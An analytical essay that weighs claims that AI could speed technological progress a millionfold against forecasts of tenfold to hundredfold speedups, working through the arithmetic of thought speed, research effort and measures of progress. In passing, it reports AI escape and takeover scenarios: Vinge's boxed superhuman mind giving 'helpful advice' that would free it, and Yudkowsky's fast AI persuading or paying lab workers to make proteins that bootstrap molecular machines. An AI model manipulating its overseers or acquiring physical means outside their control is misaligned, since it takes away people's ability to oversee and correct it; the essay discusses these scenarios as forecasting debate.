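# Could AI speed up technological progress a million times? The case against, and the dispute over putting numbers on the singularity

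## What a millionfold speedup would mean

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which technology changes so fast, usually because of superhuman artificial intelligence (AI), that ordinary forecasting fails. The word goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by his friend Ulam (1958), recalls a conversation about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the term its present sense in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He tied the singularity to the creation of minds more intelligent than ours, which he expected between 2005 and 2030, and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary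 progress.

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds the next. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat every human at all intellectual work would also design better machines than humans can. An intelligence explosion is one route to a singularity, but technology could also speed up without such an explosion. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) cites the economist Robin Hanson's model of a world where software copies of human brains do the work. In that model, the economy doubles within months, even though nobody is smarter than a human.

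Electronic parts switch far faster than nerve cells fire, so some writers suggest that a machine might think a million times faster than a person. If it did, they say, centuries of technological progress would fit into hours, or even millions of years of progress in some versions of the argument.

### Thinking, effort and progress

The claim that AI could speed up progress a millionfold starts with how fast a machine thinks and ends with how fast technology advances, with several steps in between. Speed of thought here means the number of years of one person's thinking that a machine does in one calendar year. Research effort is the total number of researcher-years that people and machines put in, regardless of the results. Progress is what that effort produces, measured in years of progress. One year of progress is the advance that technology makes in one calendar year at a stated past rate,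 such as 1% growth in productivity. The progress multiplier is the number of years of progress made in one calendar year, so a multiplier of ten means ten years of progress in one calendar year.

Suppose a laboratory builds one machine that has the abilities of a competent medical researcher but thinks a million times as fast as a human. In a calendar year, it does a million researcher-years of work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, counts roughly ten million working researchers in the world, so the machine raises humanity's annual research effort by about a tenth. Its effect on progress may be smaller still. If its best idea is a drug that needs a three-year trial in human patients, the machine has to wait three years for the result, which is three million years at its speed of thought. Patients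 get the drug no sooner than if a human laboratory had thought of it on the same day.

The figure of a million doesn't measure how many machines there would be or how well long thought turns into discoveries. A defender of the millionfold claim can fairly argue, and may be right, that both would favour AI. People would build more than one machine, and ten would match all the world's researchers year for year. A million unbroken years on one problem might also be worth more than the same years shared among a million people, who forget things and retire. MacAskill and Moorhouse list as an advantage of AI researchers that they could stay on a single problem for the equivalent of thousands of consecutive lifetimes.

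A large rise in research effort also doesn't bring an equal rise in progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a simple model from growth economics, in which researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work and discoveries get harder once the easy ones have been made. In that model, research effort has to rise about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that time, a progress multiplier of ten. If effort rises ten-million-fold, the decade produces a little over three hundred years of progress, a multiplier of about thirty.

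These factors compare the end of the decade with its beginning. If growth is steady, effort over the ten years averages about 94 times the starting level in the first case and about 620,000 times in the second. So more than six thousand times the effort produces roughly three times the progress. This version of the model is generous, because it does not yet account for slow experiments or scarce equipment.

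The return on extra effort could be even lower. In a scenario Yudkowsky calls "intelligence fizzle", millions of artificial von Neumanns get only logarithmically more done than one. Each further step forward then requires a multiple of all the effort before it, so a millionfold increase in effort yields only a handful of steps. In his account, the machines are then not worth building and life goes on much as before. He also describes scenarios of gradual acceleration and explosive growth, and people have long disputed which of the three the evidence supports. Because all three are coherent, a figure for effort cannot simply be treated as a figure for progress.

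The two are easily confused, as with AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that this in some ways did what would have taken millions of researcher-years with experimental methods. Even if the estimate is right, a million researcher-years is only about five weeks' work for the world's researchers, and nobody thinks that biology has moved forward by a million years.

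Vinge distinguished the speed of a mind from the kind of mind it is more carefully than many later writers. In arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up, he asked readers to imagine captors who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoner. The prisoner would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He called a human-like mind running this fast "weak superhumanity", and guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks would be about 57,000 years to the mind itself. "Strong superhumanity" would differ in more than speed. To illustrate, he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak kind, but that thinking about the strong kind would produce better guesses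 about a world after the singularity.

Faster components would not necessarily produce faster thought. Good expected computers to reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times that of the brain, but he thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would also have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many operations going on at once (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*). The brain does an enormous amount in parallel, so a machine that did the same work one operation at a time might need its whole advantage in pulse rate just to match the brain's speed.

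### The arithmetic

A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so at a million times human speed, a year of thinking would take about 32 seconds. An hour would be enough for 114 years of thinking, and a day for about 2,700. The same arithmetic applies to technological progress if the millionfold factor multiplies the rate of progress itself.

| Factor | Calendar time for one year | For a century | For a million years |
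|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 days | 10 years | 100,000 years |
| 100 | 3.7 days | 1 year | 10,000 years |
| 1 million | 32 seconds | 53 minutes | 1 year |
| 1 billion | 0.03 seconds | 3 seconds | 8.8 hours |

"Centuries in hours" therefore correctly describes a millionfold speedup, but "millions of years in hours" overstates it. At a factor of a million, ten hours contain about 1,140 years. Fitting a million years into ten hours would take a factor of 877 million, and fitting two million years into five hours would take 3.5 billion. The second phrase thus implies a speedup about a thousand or more times larger than the first, and a comparison of transistor and neuron speeds that yields a factor of a million does not justify that increase.

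Other famous predictions imply speedups far smaller than a millionfold. Vinge wrote that developments people had expected only in "a million years", if ever, would probably happen in the next century. Read literally, that is an average progress multiplier of 10,000, a hundredth of a millionfold speedup. He probably did not mean it literally, since the quotation marks are his and people commonly use the phrase to mean "practically never". Ray Kurzweil did mean his figure as a number, and his 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century is an average multiplier of 200.

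It also matters how long the speedup lasts. Suppose progress ran at a million times its normal rate for one hour and then returned to normal. That hour would bring 114 years of progress and the rest of the year would bring one more, so the average for the year would be about 115 times the normal rate. A forecast of a millionfold peak and a forecast of a hundredfold yearly average could therefore describe the same year. Few forecasters say whether they mean a peak or an average.

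### What counts as a year of progress

A claim that progress will speed up a millionfold is only as clear as its definition of a year of progress. Years of thinking are easy to count, at least in theory, but technological progress has no natural unit, and the available measures give very different answers.

Productivity, the output that an economy gets from given inputs, is the broadest of them. At 1% growth a year, it doubles in about 70 years and rises 2.7-fold in a century. A tenfold multiplier would bring that century's rise in ten years, which is startling but easy to picture. A millionfold multiplier would triple productivity every hour. After a year, productivity would have risen by a factor more than 4,300 digits long, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. An economy could not make "a million years of progress", measured as compound growth at 1%,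 though this does not rule out a short burst at very high speed.

Chip performance is a more exact measure, but a much narrower one. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into a decade, with the number of transistors on a chip growing a millionfold in four years. In reality that growth took about forty years, with the number doubling every two. By this measure, a year of progress is growth of about 41%, compared with 1% for productivity. If transistor counts began to double every month, a forecaster who used chips would report a progress multiplier of 24. One who used productivity might see hardly any change until somebody found a use for the chips.

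A list of dated inventions comes closer to what most people mean by progress. In the same compressed century, the first Moon landing happens in mid-1929. This method works well for the past, where the dates are known, but there is no such list for the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine what the world would have had by 2125 if technology had kept up roughly its pace of the last hundred years. The request is reasonable, but two people who try it will produce different lists, and neither will be able to show that the other is wrong.

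The size of the speedup can depend entirely on how progress is measured. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and least where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. They argue that overall progress is an average, so the world could see a century's worth of development in a decade even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress. That is right if the index gives enough weight to mathematics and software, but for a patient waiting for a treatment, the multiplier in that decade would be zero. If a forecast gives a multiplier without saying what it measures, readers will tend to assume it measures the progress they care about.

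Some writers expect a speedup of a millionfold or more, reasoning from the speed of thought. Eric Drexler and Nick Bostrom have each published a version of this figure. Others, including MacAskill and Moorhouse, reason from research effort, allow for diminishing returns, and estimate a speedup of between tenfold and a hundredfold. A third view is that nobody can yet defend any number.

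## The case for a millionfold speedup

The best-known derivation of the millionfold figure is in *Engines of Creation* (1986) by the engineer Eric Drexler. The book introduced many readers to molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building things atom by atom with molecule-sized machines. Drexler went beyond Good's comparison of pulse rates and worked out how much electricity a machine with a millionfold speedup would need and how much work it would do.

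### Drexler's calculation

Drexler began with the speed of signals, which travel through a nerve at less than a hundred metres a second and through a wire about a million times faster. A synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, responds in thousandths of a second, and experimental electronic switches of the 1980s were about a hundred million times faster. The wires would therefore limit the speed of a machine that copied the brain's layout, to about a million times that of the brain. A smaller machine would be faster still, because its signals would travel shorter distances. Drexler thought a brain-like structure could fit into a cubic centimetre and run more than ten million times as fast as the original.

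Because of the heat, he settled on a more cautious design. He assumed that a device running a million times as fast as a brain would give off a million times as much heat, or fifteen megawatts. That implies fifteen watts for the brain, a little under the usual estimate of twenty. He pictured a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of circuits and fine channels, with water rushing through under high pressure.

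In ten seconds, a machine running a million times faster than a human does ten million seconds of thinking, or about 2,800 hours. An engineer who works eight hours a day needs nearly a year to do that much. The machine therefore does an engineer-year of design every ten seconds and 360 engineer-years in an hour, which is how Drexler got centuries of work into an hour. That hour contains only 114 years of continuous thought, but it equals 360 engineer-years because a human engineer works only a third of each day.

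All of this concerns speed of thought and research effort, not the rate of technological progress. A firm with 360 engineers also does 360 engineer-years of work in a year, but no one would say it makes centuries of technological progress in that time. Drexler did expect technology to advance at astonishing speed, but he needed a separate argument about experiments to reach that conclusion, and he didn't estimate how many times faster progress would be.

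The hardware he described also didn't exist. Synapses change as a brain learns, so he proposed surrounding each electronic switch with tiny computers and molecular machines that would rebuild it as needed. Forty years later, nobody has made such a device. The calculation is best read as an estimate of what physics allows, assuming someone also works out how to make the device think.

### The number after Drexler

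Yudkowsky (2007) made the physical argument more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation at a synapse uses more than a million times the minimum energy that thermodynamics demands. He concluded that a brain could in principle compute a million times as fast without being any smaller or colder. Such a brain would do a thousand years of thinking in eight and a half hours. The argument concerns only the possible speed of thought.

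Bostrom, a philosopher, gives the same figure of a millennium in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*. His example is an emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. That means a thousand years of effort by a single mind, which is as much work as a thousand scholars do in a year.

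Bostrom's ratios are even larger. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on forms of superintelligence, he estimates that digital components run ten million times as fast as neurons and communicate about two million times as fast. The guide also gives a reason to prefer one fast mind to many slow ones. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times as fast, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one person would.

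Yudkowsky relies mostly on that difference between speed and numbers when he tries to connect fast thought with progress in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He argues that what separates the eleventh century from the twenty-first is mostly time, in the sense of events happening one after another, which he calls "serial causal depth". For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine. He points out that the chipmaker Intel could have afforded twice as many researchers but did not hire them to bring out new chips twice as fast, presumably because its later discoveries depended on its earlier ones. He thinks science as a whole benefits far more from an extra decade than from extra scientists.

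Computers can perform an enormous number of steps in sequence. A nerve cell fires around a hundred times a second, so whatever a person does in a second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps. Yudkowsky imagines people talking without a break for the last 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, which comes to about a trillion remarks. A processor from 2013 can run a hundred times that many operations in sequence in a day. As he admits, a single processor operation is very simple. Anything comparable to a remark would take a great many of them, and nobody knows how many.

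If Yudkowsky is right about serial depth, a fast mind could do something that a larger workforce can't, and the millionfold speedup would matter more for progress than the total number of researcher-years. But progress from the eleventh century to the twenty-first also required people to build furnaces, sail ships, and wait to see what would happen. A fast mind would speed up only the thinking unless its tools sped up too.

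By 2013 Yudkowsky put less weight on hardware speed than he once had. He writes that at seventeen he used to ask what would happen once computers, whose speed was then doubling every eighteen months, did the research on faster computers. He had since come to expect better algorithms to matter more, and he doubted that faster hardware would be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion. He still thought that "some sort of incredibly fast thinking" would probably arrive at some point, but he didn't say how fast.

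### Fast tools

Drexler, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all anticipated the obvious objection that a fast mind would still have to wait for slow physical work. They give much the same answer, that the tools can be fast too.

Drexler argued that engineers run so many experiments because ordinary materials are unpredictable. Nobody can calculate exactly when a forged alloy will crack, for example. Machines that place every atom would remove much of that uncertainty, so designers could often replace tests with calculations. For the remaining tests, molecular machines could build cell-sized apparatus in minutes, perform many experiments a second, and run a million experiments at once. According to the reading guide's summary, Bostrom suggests that a fast mind might cope with a slow world by being tiny or by working in a virtual one.

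Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that no law of nature makes physical action slow. Molecules interact in less than a billionth of a second, and Drexler had already published designs for molecular arms that would perform more than a million operations a second. To a mind a million times faster than ours, such an arm would seem to move about once a second, roughly the pace of a human hand. With tools like that, physical action could keep pace with thought, and progress might speed up along with it.

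The fast mind would first have to get those tools. Yudkowsky described how it might work out how proteins fold, email DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and persuade or pay somebody to mix the proteins that arrive by courier. The proteins would assemble into a crude molecular machine, which would build a better one. He guessed that this would take about a week, which a mind sped up a millionfold would experience as more than 19,000 years. He presented the plan only as the best he could think of, and suggested that a cleverer mind would find a faster one.

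Part of the scenario has since come true, because AlphaFold predicts protein structures very well. In 2013, Yudkowsky wrote that if structure prediction could be solved by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon thereafter". It hasn't followed yet. This doesn't refute him, because he was writing about a superintelligence, and only people and much weaker AI systems have had AlphaFold to work with. But it does suggest that protein folding was not the only obstacle.

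Yudkowsky also makes an economic argument that doesn't depend on nanotechnology. Most laboratories shut at night so that researchers can sleep. If instruments were the scarce resource, he reasons, laboratories would run them around the clock, as astronomers do with large telescopes and physicists with particle accelerators. He concludes that in most fields, the speed of researchers' thinking limits progress. Since nobody can buy faster brains, there has been little reason to develop faster instruments. Once thinkers became fast, investment would shift to instruments.

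This is a good argument for some speedup, but not for a factor of a million. A laboratory that opens for eight hours a day could run its instruments about three times as long. Even if the instruments also stand idle for much of the working day, using them around the clock might speed up the work ten or thirty times. Any further speedup would require faster instruments. Yudkowsky concedes that building them takes longer than rewriting a program, and that this could slow an intelligence explosion. But he suggests imagining a fast AI as a whole fast civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection, putting all its ingenuity into getting better tools, rather than as a spirit trapped in a statue, as people tend to. The wait for those tools might seem quite short to people outside the box, even if it seemed endless to those inside.

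How long it seems from inside depends heavily on the speedup. The table converts some ordinary waits into the thinker's own time.

| Event | Calendar time | At 365 times human speed | At 10,000 times | At a million times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step of kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo inside cells | 1/200 second | 2 seconds | 50 seconds | 83 minutes |
| Loading a web page | 1 second | 6 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
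| Algae doubling in number | about a day | 1 year | 27 years | 2,700 years |
| A custom protein from a quick laboratory | 72 hours | 3 years | 82 years | 8,200 years |

Supporters of the millionfold case point to fast natural machines such as kinesin and algae. These are quick by our standards, but to a mind running a million times faster than ours, even kinesin would seem to take more than an hour over each step. Biology shows that small machines can work fast and that some can copy themselves, but it offers little evidence of tools that could keep up with such a mind.

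### The time chamber

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern thinks sceptics picture fast thinkers badly and so underrate them. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* (2012), he takes an example from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*, a room where two people live through a year while one day passes outside, and asks what anybody would do with it in real life.

Gwern finds that time chambers would change surprisingly little. The people inside can't communicate with anyone and have only what they brought with them. If a researcher's hard drive fails, the replacement may be a year away. A group can spend months on a bad idea that any outsider would have caught, and everybody comes out a year older. Nobody can run a clinical trial inside. Gwern does think that hedge funds would pay to send in analysts for a year's head start, and that cheesemakers and people testing how products age would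 find the room convenient. But he argues that most projects would still have to wait for their real-world steps, an instance of Amdahl's law.

Gwern lists several ways in which a brain emulation running at 365 times human speed differs from the sealed room case, despite the apparent similarity. The emulation can use the internet, though each page would seem to take six minutes to load. While it waits for a result, it can work on something else or slow itself down. It doesn't need to carry its own supplies, because it can draw on the power stations and chip factories outside. It doesn't age, so it could take a dozen doctorates without using up its best years. He suspects that people who mock the power of a "brain in a box" are picturing the sealed room.

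His list does answer the crudest form of scepticism, but it works best at modest speeds. At 365 times human speed, a page takes an irritating six minutes, but at a million times it takes twelve days. Switching tasks keeps a fast mind from wasting effort, but it doesn't bring a project that is waiting for a drug trial any closer to completion. Gwern shows that a fast thinker could be very productive, but he doesn't try to show that technology as a whole would speed up by anything like the same factor.

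### The claim since 2025

Yudkowsky now uses a much smaller number. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and they expect speed to be one of its advantages. A transistor switches billions of times a second, while even a fast neuron fires only about a hundred times. Dividing one billion by one hundred gives a ratio of ten million. They then allow a thousand transistor operations for the work of one neural spike, which reduces the ratio to 10,000.

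A footnote to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement, adds that the comparison isn't meant to predict how many operations a spike would take. But *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, also in the supplement, treats the figure as a minimum, saying that superintelligent machines would probably reach at least 10,000 times human speed, even on today's computers. That is a hundredth of Drexler's factor, and it still refers to the speed of thought rather than of technological progress.

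Yudkowsky and Soares are more careful about progress than many people who repeat the large numbers. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the supplement, they say that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They give the example of a shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the store. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip from three hours to 72 minutes, but no car can cut it below the hour spent in the store.

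They then argue that research is more flexible than shopping, because thinking can often replace a test or make it quicker. A better reasoner may notice that existing data contain the answer, find a faster test, or run many rough tests at once and untangle the results afterwards. It might order a single bacterium with the genes to make dozens of drugs, rather than ordering the drugs one by one. If it can't decide between ten theories, it can sometimes build a device that works whichever of them is true.

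Yudkowsky and Soares's best historical example is general relativity. Astronomers tested Einstein's theory on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919, but it had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's physics could not. They say that careful thinkers could have accepted the theory on that evidence, and that waiting for the eclipse did not delay any real scientific progress. This argument is persuasive for a theory that makes exact predictions about well-measured planets, but less so for a new drug, because the facts about how patients respond to it may not be in any existing data.

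Their other example is the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take fifteen years and three billion dollars. It took thirteen years and came in 300 million dollars under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. Their work on the bottleneck did shrink it, but the whole project finished only two years early. The example supports Yudkowsky and Soares's stated view that the need for experiments slows progress less than people assume, but it doesn't show how much less.

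### From signals to thoughts

Every version of the calculation starts by comparing the speeds of parts, such as a wire and a nerve or a transistor and a neuron. Faster parts speed up thought by the same factor only if the machine needs about as many steps in a row as the brain does, and today's AI systems need far more.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), by the AI researcher Ege Erdil, calculates how quickly a language model can produce text. The graphics chips that run most AI models go through about a billion clock cycles a second. Fetching a number from even the nearest memory takes around thirty cycles, and from the next nearest a few hundred. Language models mainly multiply large grids of numbers, called matrices. A matrix multiplication big enough to use the chip efficiently takes at least 100 microseconds, and a typical model performs about 200 of them in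 sequence to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. That comes to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

So the chip goes through some twenty million clock cycles for each token, which uses up almost all of its speed advantage over neurons. In a comment under the post, Erdil estimates that 50 tokens a second is roughly 20 words a second, against perhaps one word a second for a person typing quickly. The model's output is therefore about twenty times faster than the typist's, although the chip's components are ten million times faster than neurons.

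Models have since become faster. In May 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at about 2,500 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, that it said produced more than 1,000 tokens a second. By Erdil's conversion, these speeds are roughly 1,000 and 400 words a second. That is hundreds of times faster than typing, but not close to 10,000 times, let alone a million. People also think faster than they type, and both companies were showing off unusual speed.

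Text speed is also a poor guide to how long a model takes to solve a hard problem, because many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, within the students' time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours each. The companies didn't establish how much faster the models could have gone. But a mind that thought a million times faster than a contestant would need only about a thirtieth of a second to do nine hours of work, and nothing in the result suggests that the models were that fast.

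How much faster a machine thinks than a person depends on the task, so no single ratio describes it. Erdil points out that computers multiply 32-bit numbers more than ten billion times as fast as people do, yet the language models of 2024 wrote only about twenty times as fast. Larger models also tend to be better but slower, so some speed has to be given up for quality. Machines have even reached human level at a task while working more slowly than people. In 1997, for example, chess programs on home computers could match the best human players only if they had far more time to think.

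Supporters of the millionfold case can reply that all these figures describe present designs and set no physical limit. Today's chips reuse the same circuits for different parts of a model. An engineer who works on AI chips argued in a comment under Erdil's post that if each connection in the model had its own multiplying circuit, the whole network could run one to two million times as fast as a brain, using 2024 manufacturing methods. For a model with 175 billion connections, that would take about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100, then a leading AI chip from Nvidia.

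Erdil called this speculative. He estimated that a single chip with a million billion multiplying circuits, thousands of times as many as that model needs, would cover about two square kilometres, and even light would take too long to cross it. The engineer replied that he would use thousands of smaller chips with optical links, with each group handling one layer of the network. They did not settle the matter. But the engineer didn't expect anyone to build the machine, because the same silicon earns more when slower systems share it. He also thought the physical world would begin to limit research and development at speedups far below a millionfold.

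His point about sharing silicon matters for research effort. Erdil estimates that the brain's computing power is about that of one H100, which draws 700 watts, so a million brains' worth of computing needs a million chips and 700 megawatts, nearly fifty times the power Drexler allowed. If the software were as efficient as a brain, the owner could run a million thinkers at human speed on those chips. With hardware like the engineer's, the owner could instead run one thinker a million times as fast. The research effort would be the same either way, and the fast thinker would have an advantage only on problems whose steps must be done in order.

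## Forecasts of a tenfold to hundredfold speedup

Several forecasters expect enormous speedups from AI, but far less than a millionfold. They base their estimates on the history of economic growth or on the research effort that AI could add, and they allow for obstacles that fast thinking would not remove. Most of the estimates range from threefold to a few hundredfold. Some apply to the whole economy or to biology, while the largest apply only to AI software.

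### Jumps in economic growth

In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Robin Hanson compared how long the world economy took to double in different eras. It doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, about every 900 years after farming spread, and about every fifteen years in the industrial era. So farming sped up growth by a factor of more than 250, and industry by a further factor of about 60. If another jump of similar size followed, the doubling time would fall to somewhere between three weeks and three months.

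Hanson thinks machines able to do nearly all human work could cause such a jump. Economies today can build factories quickly, but raising and training a worker takes about twenty years. If workers were software, a company could copy them as fast as it could build computers to run them on. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of brain emulations whose economy doubles roughly every month. In a year, that economy would double twelve times and become about 4,000 times as large. At the present pace, the same growth would take 180 years.

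A 180-fold speedup in economic growth does not imply a progress multiplier of 180 for technology. Most economic growth in the farming era came from having more people, who were hardly richer than their ancestors. An economy of emulations could likewise grow by making more workers and computers of the same kind. Better technology would probably contribute too, but Hanson's doubling times don't show how much.

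The evidence is also thin, since it consists of two past jumps and very rough estimates of prehistoric output. Hanson himself wrote in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) that the pattern only weakly suggests a new and faster era within the next century. Two jumps are too few to establish that a third will come, let alone how large it will be. But they make it harder to insist that growth could never speed up a hundredfold, because it has sped up by close to that much twice.

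### A century of progress in a decade

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a narrower prediction. He expects AI to let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. That is a tenfold speedup if it means 50 years in 5 or 100 years in 10, but his ranges allow anything from fivefold (50 years in 10) to twentyfold (100 years in 5).

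Amodei's estimate starts from a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his term for millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would match the research effort of the world's ten million or so researchers. Several million at a hundred times human speed would do dozens of times as much.

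He bases his tenfold figure on an argument about breakthroughs, not on a calculation from that effort. He argues that a fairly small number of breakthroughs drive most progress in biology, and that many of these are tools for measuring or altering living things. One of his examples is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence system behind it for about 25 years before anyone turned it into an editing tool. If the delay was due to a missing insight rather than a lack of equipment or funding, a larger number of talented researchers could have made the discovery sooner. Amodei guesses that with enough of them, discoveries like this could come ten times as often. He doesn't go higher because experiments, clinical trials and other factors would still limit the pace.

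CRISPR is a good example of an idea that people could have had earlier, but one example doesn't show how many other such ideas remain to be found. The factor of ten is the judgement of someone who trained as a biophysicist and runs an AI company. He may well be right, but none of the essay's calculations depends on whether the true factor is four, ten or thirty.

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same factor to technology in general, and they do offer a calculation. In their growth model, described earlier, research effort must rise about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress. They expect AI to supply the increase. They estimate that the number of human researchers grows about 4% a year, while the cognitive work AI can do grows about 25-fold a year because of more computing power and better algorithms. A 25-fold rise is growth of 2,400%, so they conclude that AI's contribution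 is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human one.

That rapid growth currently starts from a small base. Suppose AI systems do as much research as all human researchers together, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity. Two more years of 25-fold annual growth would then bring AI research effort to 625 times the human total, more than the model needs for the whole decade.

The 25-fold rate measures growth in the amount of AI work that the available chips and algorithms can produce. The calculation treats this as growth in research effort, which is correct only if the AI's work can replace a researcher's. Otherwise, the growth only provides 25 times as many assistants, all with the same gaps in their abilities. As evidence that these gaps will soon close, MacAskill and Moorhouse rely heavily on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, including multiple-choice science questions,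 software repairs and exercises in machine-learning engineering.

Benchmarks are a poor basis for that conclusion. They favour tasks with checkable answers, and much of research is not like that. Researchers have to choose worthwhile questions, notice when an instrument is faulty, and abandon projects that are unlikely to succeed. Test questions also end up in models' training data, and companies have good commercial reasons to train for well-known tests. Psychologists don't trust a new intelligence test until they have checked that it predicts something outside the test. AI researchers have done much less of this checking. A model could therefore keep improving on every benchmark in the paper and still be unable to do a researcher's job.

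The comparison of growth rates is also uneven. The figure for AI includes better hardware and software, but the figure for people is only a headcount, even though human researchers also get better computers and software each year. The sources of AI's growth also depend on one another. Companies buy more chips because each generation of models is better than the last. If algorithms stopped improving, investment might dry up too, and the 25-fold rate would fall faster than the separate trends suggest.

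One of the two authors has answered objections like these, and he concedes a good deal. He agrees that high scores don't translate directly into useful work, and that models have lacked some necessary skills, such as carrying out long tasks reliably. But he says the argument is about what would happen after parity, if parity ever comes, and sets no date for it. He thinks it unlikely that technology will be advancing ten times as fast across the board by 2030. The argument also doesn't depend on AI being superhuman at everything, or on an intelligence explosion through software alone, which he gives perhaps a 40% chance. He points out that the computing power used for training has already grown through many orders of magnitude, so it would be odd to assume that the growth must stop now.

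Arithmetic strengthens his reply about trends. For research effort to rise 600-fold in a decade, it needs to grow only about 1.9-fold a year. The 25-fold rate could therefore fall by more than 90% and, on the model's assumptions, still produce a century of progress in a decade. Doubts about the exact growth rate do little to weaken the forecast. The doubt about parity is much more serious, and MacAskill and Moorhouse make a weaker case for parity than for what would follow it. Extra copies won't help much if research includes essential work that none of them can do.

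### Years of AI progress in one year

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, covers only progress in AI. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI systems have fully automated AI research and are improving their own software while the supply of chips stays the same. The result depends on how much automation speeds up software research at the start, how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and how far software can improve. Nobody knows these quantities well, so they run their model over wide ranges of values.

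They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would take place in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, which came from both more chips and better software. The explosion they imagine comes from better software alone, so software improvements must first make up for the missing growth in chips before there is any speedup.

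In this forecast, a tenfold speedup is possible but unlikely, even after AI has taken over AI research. Others have also treated a threefold speedup as a rapid acceleration. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events. Respondents estimated how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers at various AI research tasks by 2027.

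*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed forecast in this group, predicts much faster progress than Amodei's century in a decade. A footnote mentions his forecast and his advice that people who expect something even wilder should "touch grass". *AI 2027* tells a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its own research. In the story, AI is making OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026 and 25 times as fast by August 2027.

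*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, explains where such figures come from. The multiplier compares two versions of the same company, one that uses AI in its research and one that doesn't. Neither is allowed to greatly increase its computing power. If the company without AI needs five weeks to improve its algorithms as much as the other does in one week, the multiplier is five.

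Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that research would go five times as fast at the first stage, the "superhuman coder". A company with such a system could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. Each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would make coding about a hundred times as fast. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next, so the estimate for research as a whole is lower. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that they don't know the true number and that five is their best guess.

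A "superhuman AI researcher" is as good as the best human at every part of AI research, and is also faster and cheaper. It raises the multiplier to 25, a number that comes from three methods, the most important being surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. The multiplier rises to 250 at the next stage, an AI researcher vastly better than any human one, and to 2,000 with artificial superintelligence, which is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

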